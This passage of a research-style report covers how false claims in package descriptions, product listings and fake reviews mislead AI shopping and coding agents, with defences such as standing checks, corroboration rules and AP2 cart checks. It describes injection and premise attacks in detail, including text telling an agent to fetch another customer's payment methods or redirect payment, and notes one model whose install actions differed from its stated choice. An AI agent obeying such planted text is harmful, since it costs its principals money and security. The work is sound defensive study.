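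They also tested AttriGuard on matched cases. It blocked 47.1% of authorised actions and 36.3% of unauthorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. AttriGuard did better in a live test with conflicting outside text, cutting unauthorised outcomes from 24.3% to 2.9%. It can therefore stop some diversions, but a block is weak evidence that the user had not authorised the action.

Checking the agent's actions against the user's goal doesn't catch the claim either. The user wanted a package for managing connections, and the agent is installing one. There is no planted instruction to compare with the request, and the agent reasons sensibly from a false premise.

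### A rule about who may say what

A publisher may describe its own package, but has no standing to announce that a competitor's package is frozen. Louck and colleagues turn this into a rule. Let *s* be the speaker, *u* the subject of the statement, *p* the kind of statement and *v* the value it asserts. Then

admit (*s*, *u*, *p*, *v*) if *s* = *u* or *s* ∈ AUTHORITY(*p*)

AUTHORITY(*p*) is the set of parties the platform has designated to make statements of that kind. In the example, the rule gives these results:

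| Statement | Speaker | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| poolwarden checks the health of its connections | poolwarden | poolwarden | Admitted: speaker is the subject |
| connreef is frozen | poolwarden | connreef | Rejected |
| connreef is frozen | connreef | connreef | Admitted: speaker is the subject |
| connreef is deprecated | Registry | connreef | Admitted: registry is designated |

The decision does not depend on the value *v*, so the registry only has to look up who owns connreef, not whether it is frozen.

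The registry already records who published each entry. A language model identifies the subject, kind and value of each statement in the description, and ordinary software applies the rule. If the software rejects a statement, a model finds the sentence that contains it, the software removes that sentence, and the agent chooses again. The software does not change other entries.

### Where the rule comes from

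Computer scientists developed similar rules to decide whether one organisation's computer should act on a statement from another. In an example from *Binder, a Logic-Based Security Language* (DeTreville, 2002), the personnel department of a company called BigCo signs a statement that John Smith is an employee. A file server stores this as "BigCo HR says John Smith is an employee". The statement has no effect until the server's owner adds a rule accepting BigCo HR's statements about who works there.

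*SecPAL* (Becker, Fournet and Gordon, 2006) expresses such trust with the phrase "can say". A computing cluster might have one rule that a particular security server can say who is a researcher, and another that researchers may run a certain program. The first rule doesn't extend trust to the server's statements about anything else, such as who may read a file. AUTHORITY(*p*) similarly limits trust to one kind of statement.

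Gurevich and Neeman, in *DKAL*, separate hearing a claim from knowing it. Simplified slightly, their rule is

*a* knows *x* if *a* knows that *p* said *x*, and *a* knows that *p* is trusted on *x*

In the paper's example, an online store tells Alice that she may download an article. She has learned only that the store said so. She trusts the article's publisher on this question, and once the publisher confirms that it has authorised the store, she knows that she may download the article. By the same reasoning, the agent knows only that poolwarden's publisher said connreef was frozen. It has no reason to trust that publisher about connreef, so it doesn't know that connreef is frozen.

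These systems start with signed statements in a fixed form, which identify the speaker, whereas a package description is a paragraph of marketing. Tools that extract claims from prose can find what a sentence is about and what it asserts, but usually not who wrote it, because the sentence doesn't mention its author. Louck and colleagues therefore take the publisher's identity from the registry.

### How often the attack works

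The researchers built 24 pairs of packages across four registries and ran each pair in three versions, with the bound fields favouring the honest package narrowly, moderately or strongly. They tested thirteen models on these 72 cases, but gave the two most expensive models only 24 each. The attack succeeded in 426 of 840 decisions, or 50.7%. When the researchers removed the sentence, 44 of those 426 attacks, or 10.3%, still succeeded. The table shows some of the models.

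| Model | Attack succeeded | Still chose the attacker's package after sentence removal | Still chose it with the whole description deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0 of 24 | not applicable | not applicable |
| Grok 4.3 | 3 of 72 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 34 of 72 | 4 of 34 | 0 of 34 |
| Command R7B | 45 of 72 | 7 of 45 | 22 of 45 |
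| Phi-4 | 59 of 72 | 14 of 59 | 2 of 59 |
| Mistral Nemo | 63 of 72 | 2 of 63 | 2 of 63 |

Some of the remaining choices have nothing to do with the false claim. Command R7B often chose the attacker's package even with no description, because it mistook the earlier of two dates for the later one. Still, the researchers had predicted that attacks would survive sentence removal on at most one of the thirteen models, but attacks survived on seven.

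The models' stated choices also differed from their actions. In a separate test where the model had to call an installation tool, Claude Opus 5 tried to install the attacker's package in 43 of 72 cases and GPT-5.5 in none. Adding a valid digital signature to the attacker's package gave very little protection. With one model, the attack still succeeded in 69 of 72 cases, down from all 72, and the model cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim in half of its replies.

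The attack's success rate depends on what the agent is comparing. With Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the attack succeeded every time the user asked for an "actively maintained" package, and 62.5% of the time when the user asked for the package with the more recent date in the release field. In some of those cases, the agent quoted the correct dates but still followed the false sentence.

Shopping agents resisted false claims better when they only had to compare star ratings on the page. False claims about what the ratings meant changed 6.8% of their choices, and claims about a product's condition or origin changed 3.4%. But the same model changed 52% of its choices when a seller falsely claimed that a cheaper product had been discontinued, in scenarios from a separate study of agent payments. Listings rarely include a field that could contradict such a claim, so a purchasing agent is probably most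 at risk from statements about discontinued models, lost certificates and future supply.

### Why naming the speaker doesn't help

A simpler remedy is to tell the model who wrote each description and let it judge. Louck and colleagues tried three versions of this with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and compared them with deletion:

| What the agent saw | Attacks that succeeded, of 72 | Honest choices changed |
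|---|---|---|
| Each description as a quotation from its publisher | 72 | 6.2% |
| The same, plus a warning that descriptions are unverified | 51 | 9.3% |
| The suspect sentence, marked as something that must not decide the choice | 3 | 2.8% |
| The description without the suspect sentence | 0 | 2.6% |
| No descriptions | 0 | 21.0% |

In the first version, the model attributed the claim to the publisher, then reasoned as though it were true. Even with the warning that nobody checks statements about other packages, the attack succeeded 71% of the time.

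Marking the sentence itself worked much better, probably because the note included instructions for handling the claim. But in the three attacks that still succeeded, the model treated the note as if it were an official warning about the honest package, which gave the publisher's accusation the registry's authority.

### Protection and cost compared

The researchers also compared their check with CaMeL, AttriGuard and simply deleting every description. They used 131 attacks that had succeeded without a defence and 348 choices between packages with their real published descriptions.

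| Defence | Attacks stopped, of 131 | Honest choices changed, of 348 |
|---|---|---|
| Standing check, then removal of the sentence | 130 | 0 |
| Standing check, then removal of the whole description | 131 | 0 |
| Deletion of every description | 131 | 40 (11.5%) |
| AttriGuard | 7 (5.3%) | 24 (6.9%) |
| CaMeL, strict policy | 131 | 348 (100%) |
| CaMeL, either of two looser policies | 0 | 0 |

CaMeL's strict policy stopped the attacks by blocking every package that came from a search. Its looser policies treated the registry or the publisher as trusted and let everything through. Louck and colleagues had to write these policies themselves, because CaMeL has none for package registries. Neither AttriGuard nor CaMeL was designed for this problem, so the table doesn't rank them as defences in general.

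Deleting every description is easy and stops the attack, but it removes information the agent needs. In a smaller test, the researchers read seven changed choices and judged six worse than the originals.

The standing check rarely flags honest text. It flagged 6 of 645 pairs (0.9%) across software packages and Amazon listings. Three of the five flagged packages did make a claim about another package. One, neo-async, describes itself as a replacement for async that "runs faster". Removing the flagged packages' descriptions changed none of the agent's choices. If one pair in 1,000 contained an attack, the check would flag about nine honest pairs for each attack, but most of the affected publishers would lose only a sentence or two.

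Publishers could lose more if the model marks too much text. A separate test measured the effect of sentence removal alone by having a model look for a suspect sentence in every entry, without running the standing check first. On 353 honest pairs, this changed 0.9% of choices with GPT-OSS-120B and 2.6% with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, compared with 12.7% and 21.0% when every description was deleted. But publishers who lost any text kept on average only 28% and 42% of their descriptions, partly because the model also removed harmless statements about their own packages. The standing check should therefore come first.

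### What the check misses

The researchers wrote all the attacks themselves because they could not establish which real claims about competitors were false. The check caught all 72 attacks in the main set, which is unsurprising since each was built around a claim about a competitor. It also flagged 89 of the 90 scenarios from the payment study and all 20 claims worded by a different model.

An attacker who knew about the check could get past it, but mostly by making the claim too vague to influence agents. Another model wrote 30 templates to avoid detection, and the researchers tested 29 of them on agents. All 29 passed the check on most or all packages but changed only 6 of 348 choices. When the false claim was attributed to an anonymous third party, it kept most of its influence on agents, but the check always caught it because the publisher was still the one making the claim.

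The language model that extracts claims is less reliable than the rule. Two models flagged honest pairs at similar rates but agreed on only two of the eight pairs that either flagged. Names also cause errors. The check treated "limit" in the package name "@size-limit/file" as a reference to another package. A project can also have different names in different registries, which makes it harder to tell which project a claim is about.

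A publisher has standing to say anything about itself. *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduced ToolHijacker, an attack that exploits this freedom. The attacker writes a tool's description in two parts, one to make search software retrieve the tool and the other to make the model choose it. The attacker can't see the competing tools, the search software or the model, so they refine the text using substitutes for them before publishing it.

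GPT-4o chose the attacker's tool 96.43% of the time when the tool's description had been refined on Llama-3.3-70B. Training models to ignore commands in data did not stop the attack, and a detector that looked for unusual wording missed 85.71% of the descriptions written by a language model. The standing check would also let these descriptions through, because each one describes the attacker's own tool. One attack in the comparison above succeeded for the same reason. The software removed a false claim about the competitor but left a second sentence praising the attacker's own package, which was enough for the attack to work.

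A counterparty can also change the standard an agent judges by. *Reasoning Hijacking* (Liu, Tang and Tung, 2026) describes a spam email containing a rule that only messages with active links now count as spam. The email has no links, so a model that accepts the rule marks it as safe. To write such rules automatically, the researchers had a model list common signs of spam, pick the ones a particular email lacked, and present those as the test for spam.

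With Qwen3-4B, this changed 92.7% of correct spam decisions, and 86.9% when the prompt contained a defence against injections. The same defence reduced the success rate of an ordinary injection from 100% to 64.2%. A purifier supplier whose one strength is airflow could similarly write that buyers should compare only airflow. That sentence makes no claim about a competitor, so checking the supplier's right to make such claims would not catch it. The agent should take its criteria from the principal before it reads any listings.

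### Who decides who may speak

The standing rule can also suppress true claims. If a package's maintainer warns that somebody else's package contains a security flaw, the software will remove the warning unless the platform has designated that maintainer.

Louck and colleagues suggest designating different parties to make different kinds of claims. The registry would decide whether a package is deprecated, the original project's owner would name its successor, and recognised security teams would issue warnings about flaws. On a marketplace, an accredited laboratory could report that one purifier is louder than another. A published list of such parties would be easier to audit than an agent's unstated trust in whatever it reads.

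The list also gives the platform power over competitors. A marketplace that sells its own purifiers could be slow to designate a laboratory that criticises them. Somebody has to settle disputes about who owns a project or qualifies as a security team, and Louck and colleagues don't specify who. At the least, a designated party should have to disclose when it sells a competing product.

Some platforms already restrict what sellers may say about one another. OpenAI tells developers that tool descriptions in their plugins "must not favor or disparage other plugins or services". The ban on manipulation in OpenAI's *App submission guidelines* also covers titles and other fields that a model reads. These rules restrict more than the claims a seller lacks standing to make, because OpenAI also discourages self-praise such as "best". But they can exclude true comparisons, which help buyers choose.

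### Warnings from supposed customers

Customer reviews don't fit a rule that lets sellers speak only about themselves. A marketplace wants buyers to describe products they didn't make, so it has to give them the right to report their experience. An attacker can exploit that right by posing as a buyer.

Zendel, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Voluntary Servitude*, tested this with fake safety warnings in ten kinds of travel service, including taxis and diving centres. They gave agents a page of reviews, a quarter of which were fake. Each fake review accused the legitimate providers of endangering customers and urged readers to choose a fictitious company, LocalGems. None of the fake reviews contained an instruction addressed to an AI.

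The table compares them with other text planted in the same place. The last two columns show the success rate multiplied by the share of planted texts that each commercial injection detector let through.

| Planted text | Chose LocalGems, no detector | With ProtectAI's detector | With Lakera Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety warnings | 60.4% | 60.4% | 47.1% |
| Injected instructions | 66.0% | 35.7% | 10.6% |
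| Complaints of unethical conduct | 8.2% | 8.2% | 8.2% |
| Praise for LocalGems only | 6.8% | not tested | not tested |

Accusing competitors of unethical conduct worked hardly better than praising LocalGems, so criticism alone wasn't enough. Warnings that competitors were dangerous to customers made agents rule out the legitimate providers, which left LocalGems. Claude Haiku 4.5, the most resistant of six models, chose LocalGems 9.3% of the time after reviews that said LocalGems had better service than its competitors, but 22.5% of the time after safety warnings. Four fake warnings on a page of 120 reviews succeeded 74% of the time, almost as often as 32 did (78%).

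The warnings also worked on commercial browser agents. Microsoft Edge with Copilot chose the attacker's company in all 20 trials, compared with 20% for injected instructions. Perplexity's Comet chose it in 60% of trials, compared with none for injected instructions.

Zendel and colleagues then added an instruction for the agent to treat a safety claim as unverified if only a small minority of sources made it, or if the accounts behind it resembled one another in wording, timing or structure. The agent could mention an unverified claim but needed independent support before ruling out a provider. Across three models, the attack success rate fell from 68.4% to 3.6%, although agents still mentioned the hazard in 98.4% of their answers.

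The corroboration rule worked much better than the general warning in the package tests, where 51 of 72 attacks still succeeded. The models and tasks were different, but the advice also differed. The corroboration rule specified what the agent could not do with an unsupported claim, as did the note that cut successful package attacks to three. The agents reading reviews could also compare other customers' accounts, while those choosing packages had only the two publishers' descriptions and a few bound fields.

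The attackers in this test didn't know about the rule. An attacker who did could spread the warning across several websites and vary the wording, as the paid networks that target AI search engines already do with product recommendations. The rule also delays action on genuine warnings. The first customer whose purifier catches fire is a single source, and the agent could keep recommending that model until somebody else reports a fire. The researchers did not measure this delay.

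After a single serious warning, an agent buying purifiers could reduce the delay by checking an official recall register or asking its principal before ordering. Neither step requires it to believe the reviewer, and neither should make it more likely to buy from the company the reviewer recommends.

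## Limiting what a false claim can cost at payment

Some false claims will get past every check described so far, so an agent may believe one when it pays. The principal can still limit the damage with rules that apply whatever the agent believes, such as a maximum price. Banks and sellers can enforce these rules only if they have a reliable record of what the principal allowed.

### What three signatures prove

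The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, provides such a record. The first version of AP2 uses three signed documents, called mandates:

| Mandate | Who writes it | Who signs it | What the signatures prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | The agent, from the principal's request | Principal | The principal approved this description of the task and its limits |
| Cart | Seller | Seller, and the principal if present | The seller will supply these items at this price, and the principal agreed to buy them |
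| Payment | The agent | Principal, through a device or wallet | The principal authorised this payment method for this cart |

Suppose an office asks its agent to buy an air purifier and sets no price limit. Two sellers on a marketplace have suitable models, one for $350 and one for $500. The seller of the $500 model falsely states in its description that the maker of the $350 model has discontinued it and that the $500 model is its replacement. The agent believes this and chooses the $500 model.

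The office has signed an intent mandate to buy a purifier for reception. The seller signs a cart mandate for one purifier at its listed price of $500. A manager approves the cart and the payment on a phone. All three mandates pass every check because nobody forged or altered them. None of them includes the false sentence or the $350 model. The office has overpaid by $150, and the signatures show that it agreed to the $500 price.

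AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible". If an injection leads the agent to a bad product, the protocol relies on the seller's signature and on limits the principal has set. When the seller is lying, the signature doesn't help, so only the limits protect the principal.

### Three attacks on the sample software

Debi and Zhu (2026), in *Whispers of Wealth*, first attacked AP2 with planted text in ten trials of one shopping task. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), who designed the standing check, then ran a much larger test in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*. They put three kinds of text in sellers' descriptions and ran AP2's unmodified sample software.

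| Attack | What the text does | Model | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vault Whisper | Tells the agent to look up another customer's payment methods | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 90% of 50 |
| Branded Whisper | Tells the agent to change the cart, for example by adding an item or redirecting the payment | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 56% of 50 |
| Selection Whisper | States a false fact that favours a more expensive product | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 73.3% of 90 |

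The first two attacks are prompt injections, and the third is a premise attack. The researchers reworded the injections over three rounds, which raised the first one's success rate from 32% to 90% and the second's from 14% to 56%. The three rates don't show which attack is strongest, because the models and scenarios differ. The premise attack succeeded only 23.3% of the time on the older model. Its success rate counts the agent's recommendations, not completed purchases.

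Across 17 Google models, the premise attack's success rate ranged from 23.3% to 73.3%. The rate was 41.1% for GPT-5.5 and 1.2% for Claude Opus 5, which tended to check availability with the seller or suggest a third product. But Claude Opus 5 was much less resistant to the same team's false claims about software packages, so a model's resistance in one kind of purchase is weak evidence of its resistance in another.

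The team also tested four false sentences on Google's consumer assistant, putting each on a web page for it to fetch. The assistant recommended the more expensive product in 7 to 12 of 12 trials, depending on the sentence, and never did so without a false sentence. When the researchers pasted the most effective sentence into the chat, the assistant rejected it all eight times. Its protection seems to cover what users type but not the pages it fetches, which is where sellers' text appears.

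### Checking the cart against the listing

Louck and colleagues designed a defence, A-VIP, that stops the first two attacks without judging the seller's wording.

The Vault Whisper attack works because the agent looks up payment methods by email address, and a seller's text can give it someone else's address. A-VIP has the agent request a single-use token instead. The wallet ties the token to the customer's login session, the cart and the seller, so the agent doesn't need to supply an email address.

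For Branded Whisper, ordinary software records each product and price when the agent sees the listing. It accepts the signed cart only if:

- every item matches a recorded product, price and currency;
- the quantity is no more than the principal's signed intent allows;
- the items add up to the total;
- the payment goes to the seller that displayed the product.

In one scenario, the listing showed $349 but the cart charged $401.35. The software can reject the cart just by comparing the two prices, however the seller explains the difference. These rules, together with checks for reused or duplicate mandates, caught all seven kinds of altered cart in the study.

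Louck and colleagues report no false positives. Their cart checks rejected none of 68 carts, but all 68 matched their listings, and a cart that matches always passes. The result therefore follows largely from the design and doesn't show how often honest carts fail to match. A shop that raised its price between the listing and the checkout would presumably fail the check, although tax and delivery pass if they appear as separate, disclosed charges.

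Those 68 carts all came from successful premise attacks. The software correctly accepted them because each contained a real product at its advertised price, like the office's $500 purifier.

### A question about the extra spending

To counter the premise attack, A-VIP compares the chosen product with the cheapest one in the catalogue that meets the request. If the chosen product costs more and the principal has set no budget, A-VIP asks for confirmation. It would have done so for all 68 carts. The researchers also tried 24 honest requests for which the more expensive product was the right choice. A-VIP asked for confirmation on all 16 that had no budget and none of the 8 that had one.

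Louck and colleagues conclude that setting a budget removes unnecessary questions without reducing coverage. But under their rule, the agent doesn't ask the question once a budget is set. If the office had set a budget of $500, the agent would have bought the $500 purifier without asking, and the office would still have overpaid by $150. A budget protects the office only from products that cost more than the budget. Combining a firm spending limit with a question whenever a cheaper product meets the request would be safer, but it would cause more interruptions.

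The software also has to find the cheaper product itself, because the agent, if asked what else is available, may repeat the claim that the $350 model is discontinued. The rule doesn't protect against a false claim that promotes the cheapest product. The standing check would remove most false claims about competitors first, so this rule would mainly apply to sellers' claims about their own products.

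### Which limits the protocol can carry

Version 0.2 of AP2, released in April 2026, replaced the three mandates with two. A checkout mandate covers what the agent buys, and a payment mandate covers how it pays. (Louck and colleagues tested version 0.2 but describe it in terms of the original three mandates.) A principal who will be absent can sign "open" mandates that set limits, and the agent completes them for a particular purchase. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes limits on sellers, items, payment methods, amounts and dates.

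Louck and colleagues applied two of these limits to carts corrupted by false statements, using results from 27 models. A list of permitted payees stopped all 634 redirected payments. A spending limit set at the requested price stopped all 534 inflated prices, but none of the 597 carts with an unrequested extra, because the total was unchanged. Comparing the cart with the listing catches these extras.

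A developer who copies the sample agent for purchases with a person present gets neither limit, because that agent leaves the list of limits empty and AP2's software treats an empty list as having no violations.

Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the wallet provider and the payment network (if there is one) check the limits in the payment mandate, such as the amount and the payee. The seller checks the limits in the checkout mandate, such as which items the agent may buy. A dishonest seller could skip that check, so the principal's software should repeat it before the agent pays.

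### The largest loss on a $500 purchase

Suppose the office buys the $500 purifier, and a faulty or falsely described one is worth nothing to it. Returning the purifier costs $25, and a service that holds the money until the office has inspected the purifier charges $10.

| Condition | Largest loss if the condition works | How the office could still lose $500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Whatever the card or account allows | Any false claim |
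| Price ceiling of $500 | $500 | The purifier is worthless or never arrives |
| Permitted sellers only | $500, if the price stays the same | A permitted seller lies |
| Certificate confirmed in the issuer's register | $0 from a false certificate, $500 from other claims | The seller lies about something else |
| Money released after inspection | $35 | The fault appears after the release |
| Right of return | $25 | The seller refuses the refund or disappears |
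| Confirmation by a person | $0 if the person refuses | The person approves |

A $500 ceiling stops the agent from spending more than that but doesn't ensure that the office gets anything for its money. If the product is genuine, the ceiling limits overpayment to the difference between $500 and the cheapest suitable price. A $400 ceiling would have limited overpayment to $50, but it would also have blocked an honest purchase of the $500 model. If the agent can pay once a month, a ceiling of $500 per payment allows losses of $6,000 a year, so the office also needs a limit on total spending, which AP2 provides as a separate budget limit.

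Restricting the agent to known sellers makes fraud less likely and refunds easier to pursue, but it does not reduce the largest possible loss.

AP2 has no standard condition that requires a third party to confirm a product's attributes. Developers can define new conditions, but the seller would check any condition in the checkout mandate. If the seller consulted only its own records, the "confirmed" certificate would again be just the seller's own claim. The office's own software should therefore do the register check and block the payment if the check fails.

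Holding back the money works if the office can discover the fault in time. Staff will notice within a day if the purifier is missing or too loud, but may never discover that the filter is a lower grade than advertised. The office could instead pay $400 on delivery and the remaining $100 after 60 days, which limits the loss to $400 if a fault appears in that period. AP2 can restrict a payment to certain dates, but its standard conditions don't make payment depend on an inspection.

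With a right of return, the seller holds the money until it pays a refund. The cart can include refund terms, and the seller's signature on the cart then proves that the seller offered them. That proof helps the office in a dispute, but not if the seller has disappeared.

### When a confirmation screen repeats the seller's account

The person approving a purchase, like the person reviewing a held invoice, needs evidence from a source other than the seller. In AP2, the agent prepares the purchase details, and a "trusted surface" displays them and collects the signature. This surface must be ordinary software without a language model. It can display the details accurately and still leave out what the person needs to know. An example screen in AP2's documentation shows the merchant's name, the item's name, the quantity and the price.

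For the purifier, the manager would see one item at $500. If the screen also gave the agent's reason, the manager would read the seller's false claim that the $350 model had been discontinued, and it would seem to come from the office's own assistant.

Approval can also weaken the office's position in a later dispute. AP2 includes a non-binding guide to the evidence in such cases. If an agent picks the wrong item without approval, comparing the intent with the cart can reveal the mistake. If the user approved the cart, the main evidence is a cart that contains the wrong item and that the user signed.

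A better screen would show that another seller has a suitable purifier for $350, that the marketplace still lists it as available, and that the claim that it has been discontinued comes from the seller of the $500 model. All of this is in the marketplace's records, and seeing it would give the manager a reason to question the purchase.

### What payment schemes require of sellers

Google has given AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, which continues to develop it. The protocol requires the seller to sign the checkout and makes the seller responsible for its stock and price data. It leaves the design of product catalogues to other standards and doesn't test whether descriptions are true.

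According to Louck and colleagues, Mastercard's Verifiable Intent and Coinbase's x402 also don't inspect what the seller has written. Verifiable Intent produces proof of what the customer authorised, for use in later disputes, and x402 handles cryptocurrency payments.

PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) predicts that no single standard will win. Ant International, Visa and Mastercard are working to make their protocols compatible (McConvey, *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*, 2026). Legal protection for buyers whose agents make mistakes remains unclear, according to Bramwell's *Can You Get Your Money Back* (2026).

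Banks may also lack the evidence to judge a dispute. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026) notes that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. EMVCo, the card industry's technical standards body, is developing a framework to share that information, as PYMNTS reported in *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). The framework would help a bank spot a purchase that broke the principal's limits, but it wouldn't help with the $500 purifier, because the office authorised a purifier without setting a price limit.
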